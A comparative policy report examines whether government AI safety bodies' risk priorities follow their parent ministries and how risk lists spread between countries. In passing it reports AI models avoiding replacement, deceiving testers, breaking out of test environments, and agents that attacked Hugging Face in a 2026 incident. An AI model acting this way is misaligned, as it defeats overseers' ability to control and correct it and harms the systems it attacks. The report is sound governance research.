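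The contributors take the subject more seriously than these figures suggest. In its executive summary, the Consensus lists AI that resists oversight or undermines human control as one of three critical research priorities, and describes it as already "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The Consensus is more cautious about the largest danger, loss of control. It says that models have shown limited abilities of this kind in some experiments, for instance to avoid being replaced, but that current abilities are not enough for people to lose control. It adds that people could also lose control without AI resisting them, because someone might deliberately release highly autonomous systems or institutions might gradually hand over too much influence to AI.

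The Consensus is fairly weak evidence about Singapore's digital ministry, because three academics and researchers led the writing and the steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, who also led work on the EU Code. The ministry's interests are easier to see in the framing. The introduction expresses the hope that safety research will let people "embrace AI with confidence", and a companion report of about 30 pages covers managing the risks of agents, partly because doubts about their reliability discourage companies from using them. Singapore's own choices therefore fit the ministry's mission moderately well, although the tests it led mostly cover misuse.

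### Japan, South Korea and Canada

The joint tests are a poor basis for judging the remaining three institutes, because the participants agreed on the subjects together. Nine bodies with very different parent organisations all studied leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. The tests show how ideas can spread through the network, but not what each institute would have chosen alone.

There is slightly more evidence on South Korea than on the other two. Its institute ran its own version of the agent test and worked with Singapore's on the office tasks, where both focused particularly on testing methods. That focus fits a research institute under a science ministry, but Singapore's institute, which is under a digital ministry, shared it. The Korean case is therefore consistent with the idea that ministries explain institutes' priorities, but adds little support for it.

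Japan repeated part of the language test in Japanese under slightly different technical conditions, and a Japanese research institute had created one of the datasets. An economy ministry concerned with standards might well want this kind of careful measurement, but so might a science ministry. Canada took part in both exercises and hosted the Vancouver meeting, but neither fact is evidence of an industry ministry's priorities. Judging either country would require a research agenda or a series of tests that its institute had chosen for itself.

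## Do the risk priorities follow the parent ministry?

On the public evidence, risk priorities only partly follow the parent ministry. The ministry's mission correctly predicts the main emphasis of China's binding rules and of the French institute's work, but not that of the EU AI Office, and mostly not that of Britain's AISI. Even where the prediction is correct, other explanations fit about as well.

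### Six bodies side by side

The table leaves out Japan, South Korea and Canada because their institutes have published too little work on topics they chose themselves. China has two rows because its guidance and its binding rules stress different risks.

"Strong" means that a body requires action on a risk, or devotes a governing principle, a main programme or a large share of its tests to it. "Some" means that the risk appears but has lower priority, and "none" means that it does not appear in the outputs compared here.

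| Body and kind of output | Parent | Content control | Misuse | Misalignment | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260, guidance | CAC | Some: warns of illegal output | Strong: separate heading for cyberattacks | Strong: a principle on preventing loss of control | Some: mentions emotional dependence |
| CAC, binding rules and required tests | CAC itself | Strong: 400 or more test questions on core values | Some: labels help against fraud, but no weapons questions | None: no test for it | Strong: detailed duties for companion chatbots |
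| EU AI Office, code for meeting binding duties | Digital directorate | Some: companies must consider hateful or false content | Strong: CBRN and cyberattacks compulsory | Strong: loss of control compulsory | Some: companies must consider it but may rule it out |
| AISI, research and tests | DSIT until July 2026, then Cabinet Office | None: proposes no forbidden answers | Strong: three of six domains | Strong: alignment grants and tests | Some: studies of emotional reliance |
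| CAISI, tests of Chinese models | Commerce Department | None: counts Party narratives but bars no answers | Strong: cyber tests in every report | None: no test for it | None: no test for it |
| INESIA (France), tests | Security secretariat and economy ministry | None: looks for foreign manipulation | Strong: most of its four strands | Some: an unclear strand on agents | None: no strand for it |
| Singapore's institute, joint tests it led | Digital ministry | None: no political questions | Strong: about 65% of language-test prompts | Some: agents that carelessly leak passwords | Some: privacy prompts |

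No second coder has checked these ratings, so a one-step difference between two bodies means little. Differences within a row are more reliable because they compare risks in the same kind of document.

Misuse rates "strong" in six of the seven rows, under parents as different as a market regulator and a defence secretariat. The parent ministry varies between the bodies, so it cannot explain an emphasis that nearly all of them share. Anyone who predicts that a particular body will emphasise misuse will probably be right, whatever ministry it belongs to. Ratings for the other three kinds of risk vary more, so they test the ministerial explanation better.

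### How the coding changes the shares

The EU Code has four compulsory risks. CBRN and cyber offence are misuse risks, although CBRN also covers accidents. Loss of control is a misalignment risk. Harmful manipulation is harder to classify, and the rule of classifying risks by their remedy does not help, because the Code prescribes the same procedure for all four.

The European Commission's text defines manipulation as distorting people's beliefs or behaviour "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The word "targeting" suggests deliberate misuse by a person. But the definition also mentions the exploitation of protected characteristics and people who cannot reasonably detect the influence, which is the language of consumer protection. A model that deceives its own operators falls under a separate risk, loss of control, where the Code lists deception.

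UK AISI's six domains take more judgement to classify. Cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse are straightforward. The chapter on autonomous systems is mostly about models evading human control, but the institute's one-sentence definition of that domain starts with "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control".

Human influence can take three labels, all of them supported by AISI's own text:

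- **Consumer harm.** AISI studies one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and subtle influence on users for commercial ends.
- **Misuse.** It plans to apply what it learns to social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into helping with a cyberattack.
- **Misalignment.** In one of its experiments, a player questions another over chat to work out that person's gender, and the other may lie. A chatbot can play either part. AISI describes the skills involved as a critical link in the chain of events that could lead to loss of control.

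The next table shows how much these choices matter. Societal resilience counts as consumer harm throughout, although only part of it fits.

| List and coding | Misuse | Misalignment | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: manipulation as misuse | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 (25%) | 0 |
| EU: manipulation as consumer harm | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
| EU: manipulation as both | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
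| UK: main subject of each domain | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 (17%) | 2 (33%) |
| UK: literal wording of the definitions | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 | 1 (17%) |
| UK: every label that fits | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 (33%) | 2 (33%) |

Misuse comes first under every coding of both lists, so that result is fairly safe. Second place depends on the coding. In the British list, misalignment can rank behind consumer harm, tie with it or be missing. A defensible coding could therefore support either the claim that a science ministry cares about misalignment or the claim that it doesn't.

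Choosing a different list can change the result even more. An appendix to the Code names ten "propensities" of models that could lead to systemic risk. Seven fit misalignment, including power-seeking, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. The other three (hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance) are closer to consumer harm. None is misuse, as one would expect in a list of things models tend to do by themselves. The four compulsory risks are still the better guide to priorities, because companies must assess each of them, whereas the propensities are only possible sources of risk to take into account.

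### How the predictions did

| Parent | Prediction | What the outputs stress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC (China) | Content control first, weapons and misalignment far lower | As predicted in binding rules, but not in guidance | Right for binding rules |
| Digital directorate (EU) | Consumer harm | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Wrong |
| DSIT (UK) | Open scientific questions, including alignment, and some online harm | Much alignment research, but cyberattacks and weapons listed first | Mostly wrong |
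| Commerce Department (US) | Comparisons with foreign products, standards that suit industry | Comparisons with Chinese models, mainly on cyberattacks | Mixed |
| Security secretariat and economy ministry (France) | Misuse and foreign interference | Both | Right |
| Digital ministry (Singapore) | Reliable products and protection of their users | Leaks and fraud, but also a large share of jailbreaks and crime | Mixed |
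| Economy, science and industry ministries (Japan, South Korea, Canada) | Standards, testing methods, commercial adoption | Mostly tests agreed with other institutes | Cannot be scored |

China is the prediction's clearest success because the condition for refuting it was set in advance. The prediction would have failed if China had introduced obligations or tests for weapons or loss of control as heavy as those for political content, but none has appeared. They still could, since a senior foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. The CAC's strict rules on companion chatbots were not part of the prediction, but they do not contradict it.

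The parent ministry fails just as clearly to explain the EU's priorities. The Code's drafters mention an AI Safety unit inside the directorate, but treating that unit as the real parent would not save the explanation. The explanation would then be only that a safety unit stresses safety, which is true of almost any unit with a descriptive name and is no longer a claim about ministries.

The prediction for Britain was right about alignment but wrong about the order of priorities, because AISI's agenda puts cyberattacks and weapons first. AISI has not been under the Cabinet Office long enough for a second prediction to be judged.

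The prediction for the US was only partly right. CAISI does compare Chinese products with American ones, as predicted, but the institute's priorities changed sharply in 2025 even though its parent ministry stayed the same, which the prediction did not allow for.

The correct prediction for France is weaker evidence that priorities follow the parent ministry than the table suggests, because misuse was the most likely priority for any body and we would expect nearly the same programme from the EU Code.

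Several of the other predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. Fraud by an AI agent's user is misuse, but preventing it also protects the customers of digital products, so almost no test Singapore's institute could have chosen would have clearly contradicted its ministry's mission. The South Korean prediction, an interest in testing methods, would fit every institute that runs tests. The Canadian prediction, "commercial adoption", was even weaker because it is an aim rather than a risk, and any kind of safety work can be presented as a way to encourage it.

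### How often chance would produce a match

Two correct predictions among six scored bodies may sound like modest support. A simplified example shows why it is very little.

Suppose the ministerial explanation predicts a different top risk for each of four bodies: content control for the first, consumer harm for the second, misuse for the third and misalignment for the fourth. Now suppose ministries have no influence and the four risks are assigned at random, one to each body. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible assignments.

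| Correct predictions | Orderings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | 8 | 33% |
| 0 | 9 | 38% |

Exactly three correct predictions are impossible, because if three are right, the only risk left for the fourth body is also the right one. Random matching would give two or more correct predictions in 7 of the 24 possible orderings, or 29% of the time. Four correct predictions would therefore be fairly good evidence for the explanation, but two would be almost no evidence.

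In practice, several bodies can have the same top risk. If each of the four bodies picks one of the four risks at random, independently of the others, 67 of the 256 possible combinations (26%) give two or more correct predictions. Two correct predictions could therefore still easily be luck. With nine bodies choosing this way, at least five predictions would have to be correct to bring the probability of doing so well by luck just below 5%.

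Even that calculation is too favourable to the explanation, because it assumes that the bodies choose separately, when several of them design tests together. It also treats all four risks as equally likely choices, although the bodies are plainly most likely to choose misuse. If every body put misuse first, the explanation would always be right about exactly one of the four bodies in the example, so that one success would not be evidence for it.

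### Separating the ministry from other causes

**Political system.** China is the only one-party state among the countries compared, and the only one where content control is rated "strong". The CAC's mission and the Party's wish to control political speech would both lead to the same rules, so the rules can't be used to tell which of them matters. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a comparison by Giardini and Fritz, who related differences in the two countries' content standards to their social and political priorities.

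A Chinese overseer under another ministry would help to separate the ministry's influence from the country's. The nearest example is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is affiliated with the industry ministry but also put hazardous chemicals under "content security". The academy is only one case, but seven agencies also signed the 2023 measures. Both facts suggest that the emphasis on content extends well beyond the internet regulator.

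Risk priorities can differ by type of document. TC260 drafted both the safety framework and the content test. In the framework's third version, TC260 calls for research into shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but the content test lists no such risks. The regulator and the political system are the same for both documents, so neither can explain the difference.

Outside contributors do not explain the difference between the framework and the content standard well either. Sheehan and Singer found companies including Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of the framework's second version, but Alibaba also helped to draft the content standard. The most likely reason for the difference is that the framework lists possible dangers, while the standard sets out what an assessor should check now.

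Comparing similar documents also makes Britain and the EU look more alike. The AI Office's 2025 call for technical help is much closer to a research agenda than the Code is. Its six lots match AISI's six domains, except that it includes software for testing agents instead of crime.

The change of president best explains why the American institute dropped individual rights from its priorities, but some of the Commerce Department's work continued under both parties. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Trump's first administration positioned NIST to compete with China in international standards bodies. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. Siddiqui and colleagues considered the second Trump administration's avoidance of the word "safety" the most notable change so far, though they seem to have written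 before the institute received its new mandate.

Competition with China therefore remained a priority through changes of president, which is probably the best American evidence that parent ministries explain priorities. This evidence is of limited use here because competition is not one of the four kinds of risk. The department's mission may explain why CAISI tests Chinese models, but not why it tests them for cyberattacks.

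**Legal powers.** Legal powers alone do not determine which risks a body stresses. The CAC and the European Commission can both compel companies, but the CAC uses its powers mostly on content and users' wellbeing, while the Commission has built its code around catastrophic risks. The line between rules and guidance is also less sharp than the table implies. CSET (2025) describes a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow the EU Code, which means regulators will assume they comply with the Act, although the Code itself does not call adherence conclusive. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng argues that Chinese companies have a reason to follow the voluntary framework because it can win them users' trust.

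The age of a body's powers seems to matter more than its parent ministry. The CAC, Italy's data protection authority and the FTC all applied laws they already enforced to chatbots, and their priorities are easy to predict from those laws. AISI and CAISI had no such laws to apply, and the AI Office received a new one with its own definition of risk. The priorities of these three bodies are much harder to predict from their parent ministries.

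If this is right, the laws an agency inherits shape its priorities more than its place in government does. Most of the evidence comes from a few agencies acting on one kind of product, so the pattern could be a coincidence. If the pattern holds, the move of Britain's AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office should change its research less than a new law would, because AISI had no legal powers before the move and has gained none since.

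## Why official risk lists resemble each other

Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control appear in the Chinese framework, the EU Code and the agenda of Britain's AISI, although the bodies responsible for them have very different parent ministries. Governments may have copied each other, consulted the same experts, taken their categories from AI companies, or reacted separately to the same models. Each explanation can be checked against the dates, wording and authors of the documents.

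### Four ways in which policies spread

*Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) defines policy diffusion as the influence of other governments' policies on a government's own. Governments can also converge on similar policies without influencing each other, as when two governments ban the same pesticide after it poisons people in both countries. Gilardi (2016) therefore treats convergence as a possible reason to study diffusion, not as diffusion itself.

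Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking policies in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of four mechanisms. Each has at least a rough equivalent in AI policy:

- **Learning.** Policymakers adopt what has worked elsewhere or avoid what has failed. The experts who drafted the EU Code recommended AISI as a model for recruiting staff, presumably because it had succeeded in hiring researchers.
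- **Imitation.** Policymakers copy a prominent government because its policy seems the right thing to have, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Biden administration set up its model testing to mirror the British and EU institutes. The European part is doubtful, because the EU AI Office dates only from 2024.
- **Competition.** Policymakers respond to a rival for fear of losing business or investment. At a workshop on the EU Code, one participant wanted fewer requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.
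- **Pressure.** A more powerful government compels or pays others to act. In Shipan and Volden's study, state governments did this to cities. The EU has similar power over France, whose AI institute helps to implement the AI Act.

### Ministerial mission and three rivals

The idea that a ministry's mission shapes its priorities is much older than AI policy. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies develop a shared view of their main task, put less energy and money into other work, and resist new duties that do not fit. J. Edgar Hoover's FBI, for example, long avoided drug cases.

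Wilson's argument is mostly about effort, and adding a heading to a risk list takes very little. A ministry's mission should therefore predict its budgets, tests and inspections better than it predicts the headings on its list.

The first rival explanation is that governments take advice from the same experts, although this overlaps with diffusion. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) describes a school of researchers who trace the spread of policies to expert communities and international organisations. Unlike governments copying each other, however, shared experts can lead two governments to similar lists even if neither pays attention to the other.

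Yoshua Bengio, for example, led the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit, and helped lead the safety chapter of the EU Code. In October 2023, he, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started a series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Yao, Zhang and Marietje Schaake were senior advisers to the first International AI Safety Report, and Schaake also worked on the Code's safety chapter.

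The categories could also have come from the companies' own safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Companies began publishing them that September.

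The last rival explanation is that governments saw the same new abilities in AI models and independently reached the same conclusions. On this account, a commerce ministry would worry as much as a science ministry about a model that can hack a bank.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After foreign results are known | Refers to those results and adapts the policy | Officials who studied the foreign policy |
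| Imitation | Soon after a prominent government acts | Close copies | Local officials using a foreign text |
| Competition | When a rival changes its rules | Stresses investment and innovation | Economic officials and companies |
| Pressure | After a law, demand or threat | Uses the stronger government's terms | The stronger government sets the terms |
| Ministerial mission | Little change unless the mission changes | The ministry's older vocabulary | The ministry's own staff |
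| Shared experts | Soon after experts meet or report | The experts' technical terms | The same names in several countries |
| Company frameworks | After companies publish theirs | The companies' categories | Companies as drafters or commenters |
| Same capabilities | Soon after models gain an ability, in many countries at once | Differs between countries | Unconnected groups |

The prediction about the timing of imitation is based on Shipan and Volden's study of cigarette regulation in American cities, which found that the effect of imitation faded sooner than those of the other mechanisms. The prediction is fairly weak, because cities regulating cigarettes may be a poor guide to governments regulating AI.

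### From Bletchley to Framework 3.0

"Order only" in the table means that one document came after another but nothing else is known to connect them.

| Date | Document | Connection with earlier documents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First company safety frameworks | Starting point |
| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Order only |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Order only |
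| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies promise frameworks of a kind that three of them already had |
| September 2024 | China's Framework 1.0 | Echoes part of the US order almost word for word |
| January 2025 | First International AI Safety Report | Commissioned at Bletchley |
| July 2025 | EU Code | Shares a leading author with the report and echoes company frameworks |
| September 2025 | China's Framework 2.0 | Expands version 1.0; a Chinese expert says it follows international practice |
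| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Sequel to the first |
| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Echoes some tasks in the 2023 order |
| 14 September 2026 | China's Framework 3.0 | Cites unnamed industry reports of incidents |
| 21 September 2026 | UN panel's first brief | Analyses the Hugging Face break-in; Bengio co-chairs the panel |

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and warned about problems of control. China signed it, so its government had endorsed all three themes, at least in outline, ten months before TC260 published its first framework. President Biden signed the American order only two days before the declaration, so the dates don't show that either text influenced the other, though American officials worked on both.

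Governments sometimes cite each other's documents. In April 2024, a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2024) quoted a British government report on how AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and design weapons, then cited Biden's executive order on the same dangers. The letter shows that the British report reached American legislators, but not that it changed their minds.

The influence of the company frameworks is clearer in the EU Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The threats in these frameworks included help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and automated AI research. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, had counterparts to all of these. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, is even closer to the final text. It covered cybersecurity,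 CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, which nearly match the Code's four compulsory risks.

Supporters of the March 2025 draft also argued that companies could comply more easily if the Code resembled their existing frameworks. This is the best-supported case of an official list borrowing from companies, because the categories are similar, the company frameworks came first and supporters gave a reason to borrow. But the drafters did not always follow OpenAI. It dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, while the final Code, published three months later, kept manipulation.

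From then on, governments also influenced companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that both the EU Code and a Californian law, SB-53, require large developers to have frontier safety frameworks. A company framework written in 2026 may therefore resemble the Code only because the company is complying with it.

Stelling and colleagues also found that the twelve frameworks they scored mostly used predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and had few processes for finding unknown risks. A government that borrows those categories may overlook the same dangers that the companies do.

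Governments also removed risks from their lists at about the same time. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit in February, and the EU drafters made discrimination an optional risk to assess in March. Gilardi notes that researchers can study diffusion in the policies governments abandon as well as those they adopt. Competition or American pressure could explain this sequence, but no document reviewed here connects the three decisions.

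### How weapons and loss of control entered China's framework

In version 1.0, TC260 included an item on the misuse of "dual-use" technologies. The item closely follows the American order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". CNAS (2023), a think tank, published part of that definition with comments.

| US order, October 2023 | Official English text of Framework 1.0, September 2024 |
|---|---|
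| "serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | "serious risks to national security, economic security, and public health security" |
| "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" |
| "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons | "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles |
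| "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| "a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets" |

The similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A translator who knew the order could have borrowed some of its phrases, but would be unlikely to add a second example about automated attacks on many targets. TC260 may have used another text based on the order. Even so, the wording is strong evidence of diffusion, although no Chinese official is known to have acknowledged the source.

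Imitation fits better than the other three mechanisms. The American order was less than a year old, so TC260 had few results to learn from. The US had no obvious way to make a Chinese committee adopt the sentence, and copying it offered little commercial advantage.

Imitation explains version 2.0 much less well. By September 2025 the American order was almost two years old and had been revoked eight months earlier, yet TC260 gave weapons more space. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the preface attributed the update to AI breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including reasoning models and small, efficient open models. This supports the explanation based on new capabilities, though one would expect a committee to give a respectable reason in a preface, whatever its motives.

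TC260 seems to have taken loss of control from a different source. It used the first two examples in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) but not the third, a model that evades human control through deception. Instead, it wrote about AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. In March 2024, the scientists at the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues had called for "red lines" against AI that copies itself or seeks power.

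The similar ideas and Tsinghua's role in the meetings suggest that shared experts influenced the framework. The evidence is weaker than for the weapons item, because AI researchers had discussed self-replication and power-seeking for years. TC260 added deception only in version 3.0, after reports of models deceiving their testers. It had not copied deception from the American order earlier, so the reports probably influenced it more than the order did.

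Company frameworks explain little of this resemblance. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI among the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework. TC260 could have read the American frameworks, but its wording is closer to the order's.

The CAC's mission doesn't explain its list any better, since regulating the internet has little to do with nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs suggests a different bureaucratic motive, that the CAC uses TC260 and the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. A regulator with that aim would have good reason to add any dangers other governments were discussing. Its list would then grow with international debate, while its inspectors kept checking much the same things.

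### How attacks by AI agents entered the lists in 2026

Within about ten weeks of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, TC260 and a UN scientific panel had published warnings about such conduct, and the British government was discussing it. These responses fit the new-capabilities explanation better than the Chinese weapons item does.

Some officials were concerned about agents before the July incident. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two ministries published their policy on agents on 8 May. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) explains the policy. President Trump's order on advanced models followed on 2 June. The July incident therefore cannot have prompted either the policy or the order, but it gave later authors an example.

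In version 3.0, TC260 wrote that models had repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. AISI had published results on such simulated attacks that spring, but TC260 doesn't name its sources.

Much of the Chinese evidence probably came from abroad. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk American companies were discussing. If TC260 was responding to American accidents, it was learning from abroad, but this is not policy diffusion as Gilardi and Wasserfallen define it, because an accident at OpenAI is not a government policy. This report counts it as an indirect response to new capabilities.

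Expert meetings may also have contributed. In Munich in February 2026, Tsinghua researchers and the Brookings Institution discussed misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University, 2026), a report on the same subject, followed in March. In April, scientists at the London meeting of the International Dialogues warned that groups with limited technical skill might master some state-level cyberattacks within a year. TC260 warned in September that AI lets attackers carry out complex attacks using ordinary language. That timing doesn't show that the meetings influenced TC260, because anyone following the news about Anthropic's Mythos could have reached the same conclusion.

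The effect of shared experts is clearer in the UN brief. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The EU Code defines it as people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio helped lead the work on both documents. The UN panel has 40 members, so he cannot have determined its conclusions alone, but the similar wording and his role in both documents fit the explanation that shared experts make official risk lists alike.

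The incident could have entered the lists as something other than misalignment. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical failure of alignment. They would give more weight to ordinary corporate liability. The panel itself says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, but it is more concerned that agents can adopt their own goals and hide their actions.

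Tucker and colleagues have a point about prevention, since better containment could have stopped the break-in whatever the agents' aims. That doesn't make misalignment the wrong label, because OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. The disagreement shows that new capabilities explain why governments reacted, but not which heading they chose. TC260 put autonomous attacks under effects on cybersecurity, the subject it already worked on. The UN panel chose loss of control, which the scientist leading it had worked on for years. In this episode, each body's mission and experts seem to have shaped how it described an event that both already had reason to discuss.

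Dates also cannot show why some tasks in the American order resemble those in Biden's order, a similarity noted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Officials may have reused the earlier text, or Mythos may have led them back to the same measures.

### Shared headings and local enforcement

These explanations can be combined. Diffusion, defined broadly to include experts and companies, could provide the lists' headings, while each ministry's mission determines which of those risks receive money, tests and enforcement. This matches Wilson's argument about effort, and it would explain why the lists look more alike than the ministries' work on the risks.

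China fits this account best. TC260's framework includes weapons and loss of control, but the tests the CAC requires mostly cover content. The French institute also fits fairly well, because it combines the EU's headings with the security secretariat's concern about foreign interference.

The EU AI Office fits the combined account poorly. The headings in its Code came largely from experts and companies, but the office also enforces them and funds work on them. The AI Act explains this enforcement and spending better than the directorate's older mission does.

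The American institute is also a problem for this account, because its political leaders changed its tasks while it stayed in the Commerce Department. A better account would be that the lists have similar headings because governments share ideas, while inherited laws and political leaders determine what each government does next. A ministry's mission would then matter mainly where the ministry already enforces laws tied to it, as in China.

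This version risks explaining everything. If every similarity counts as diffusion and every difference as the effect of law or politics, no document could contradict it. It therefore needs predictions that could fail:

- **Headings.** Suppose a government whose officials had not joined the summits, consulted the shared experts or used the company frameworks still produced the same three headings. Diffusion would then be unnecessary. Drafting records showing that TC260 wrote its weapons item before October 2023 would also refute the claim that it borrowed from the American order.
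- **China.** The account predicts that the mandatory standard on agents, due around the end of 2027, will concentrate on permissions, identity and network security. If the CAC instead requires tests of whether a model resists shutdown, and enforces them as strictly as its content tests, without a new law or an order from the leadership, the account is wrong about China.
- **The EU.** The AI Office should enforce the Code's four compulsory risks, because the AI Act and the Code give it that task. If it mostly pursues consumer harm that companies may leave out of their assessments, the older explanation based on the directorate's mission would deserve another look.
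- **Britain.** If AISI shifted lastingly towards emergency planning under the Cabinet Office, without new instructions or powers from ministers or Parliament, that would support the older explanation, provided that the shift did not simply follow another incident like those of July.
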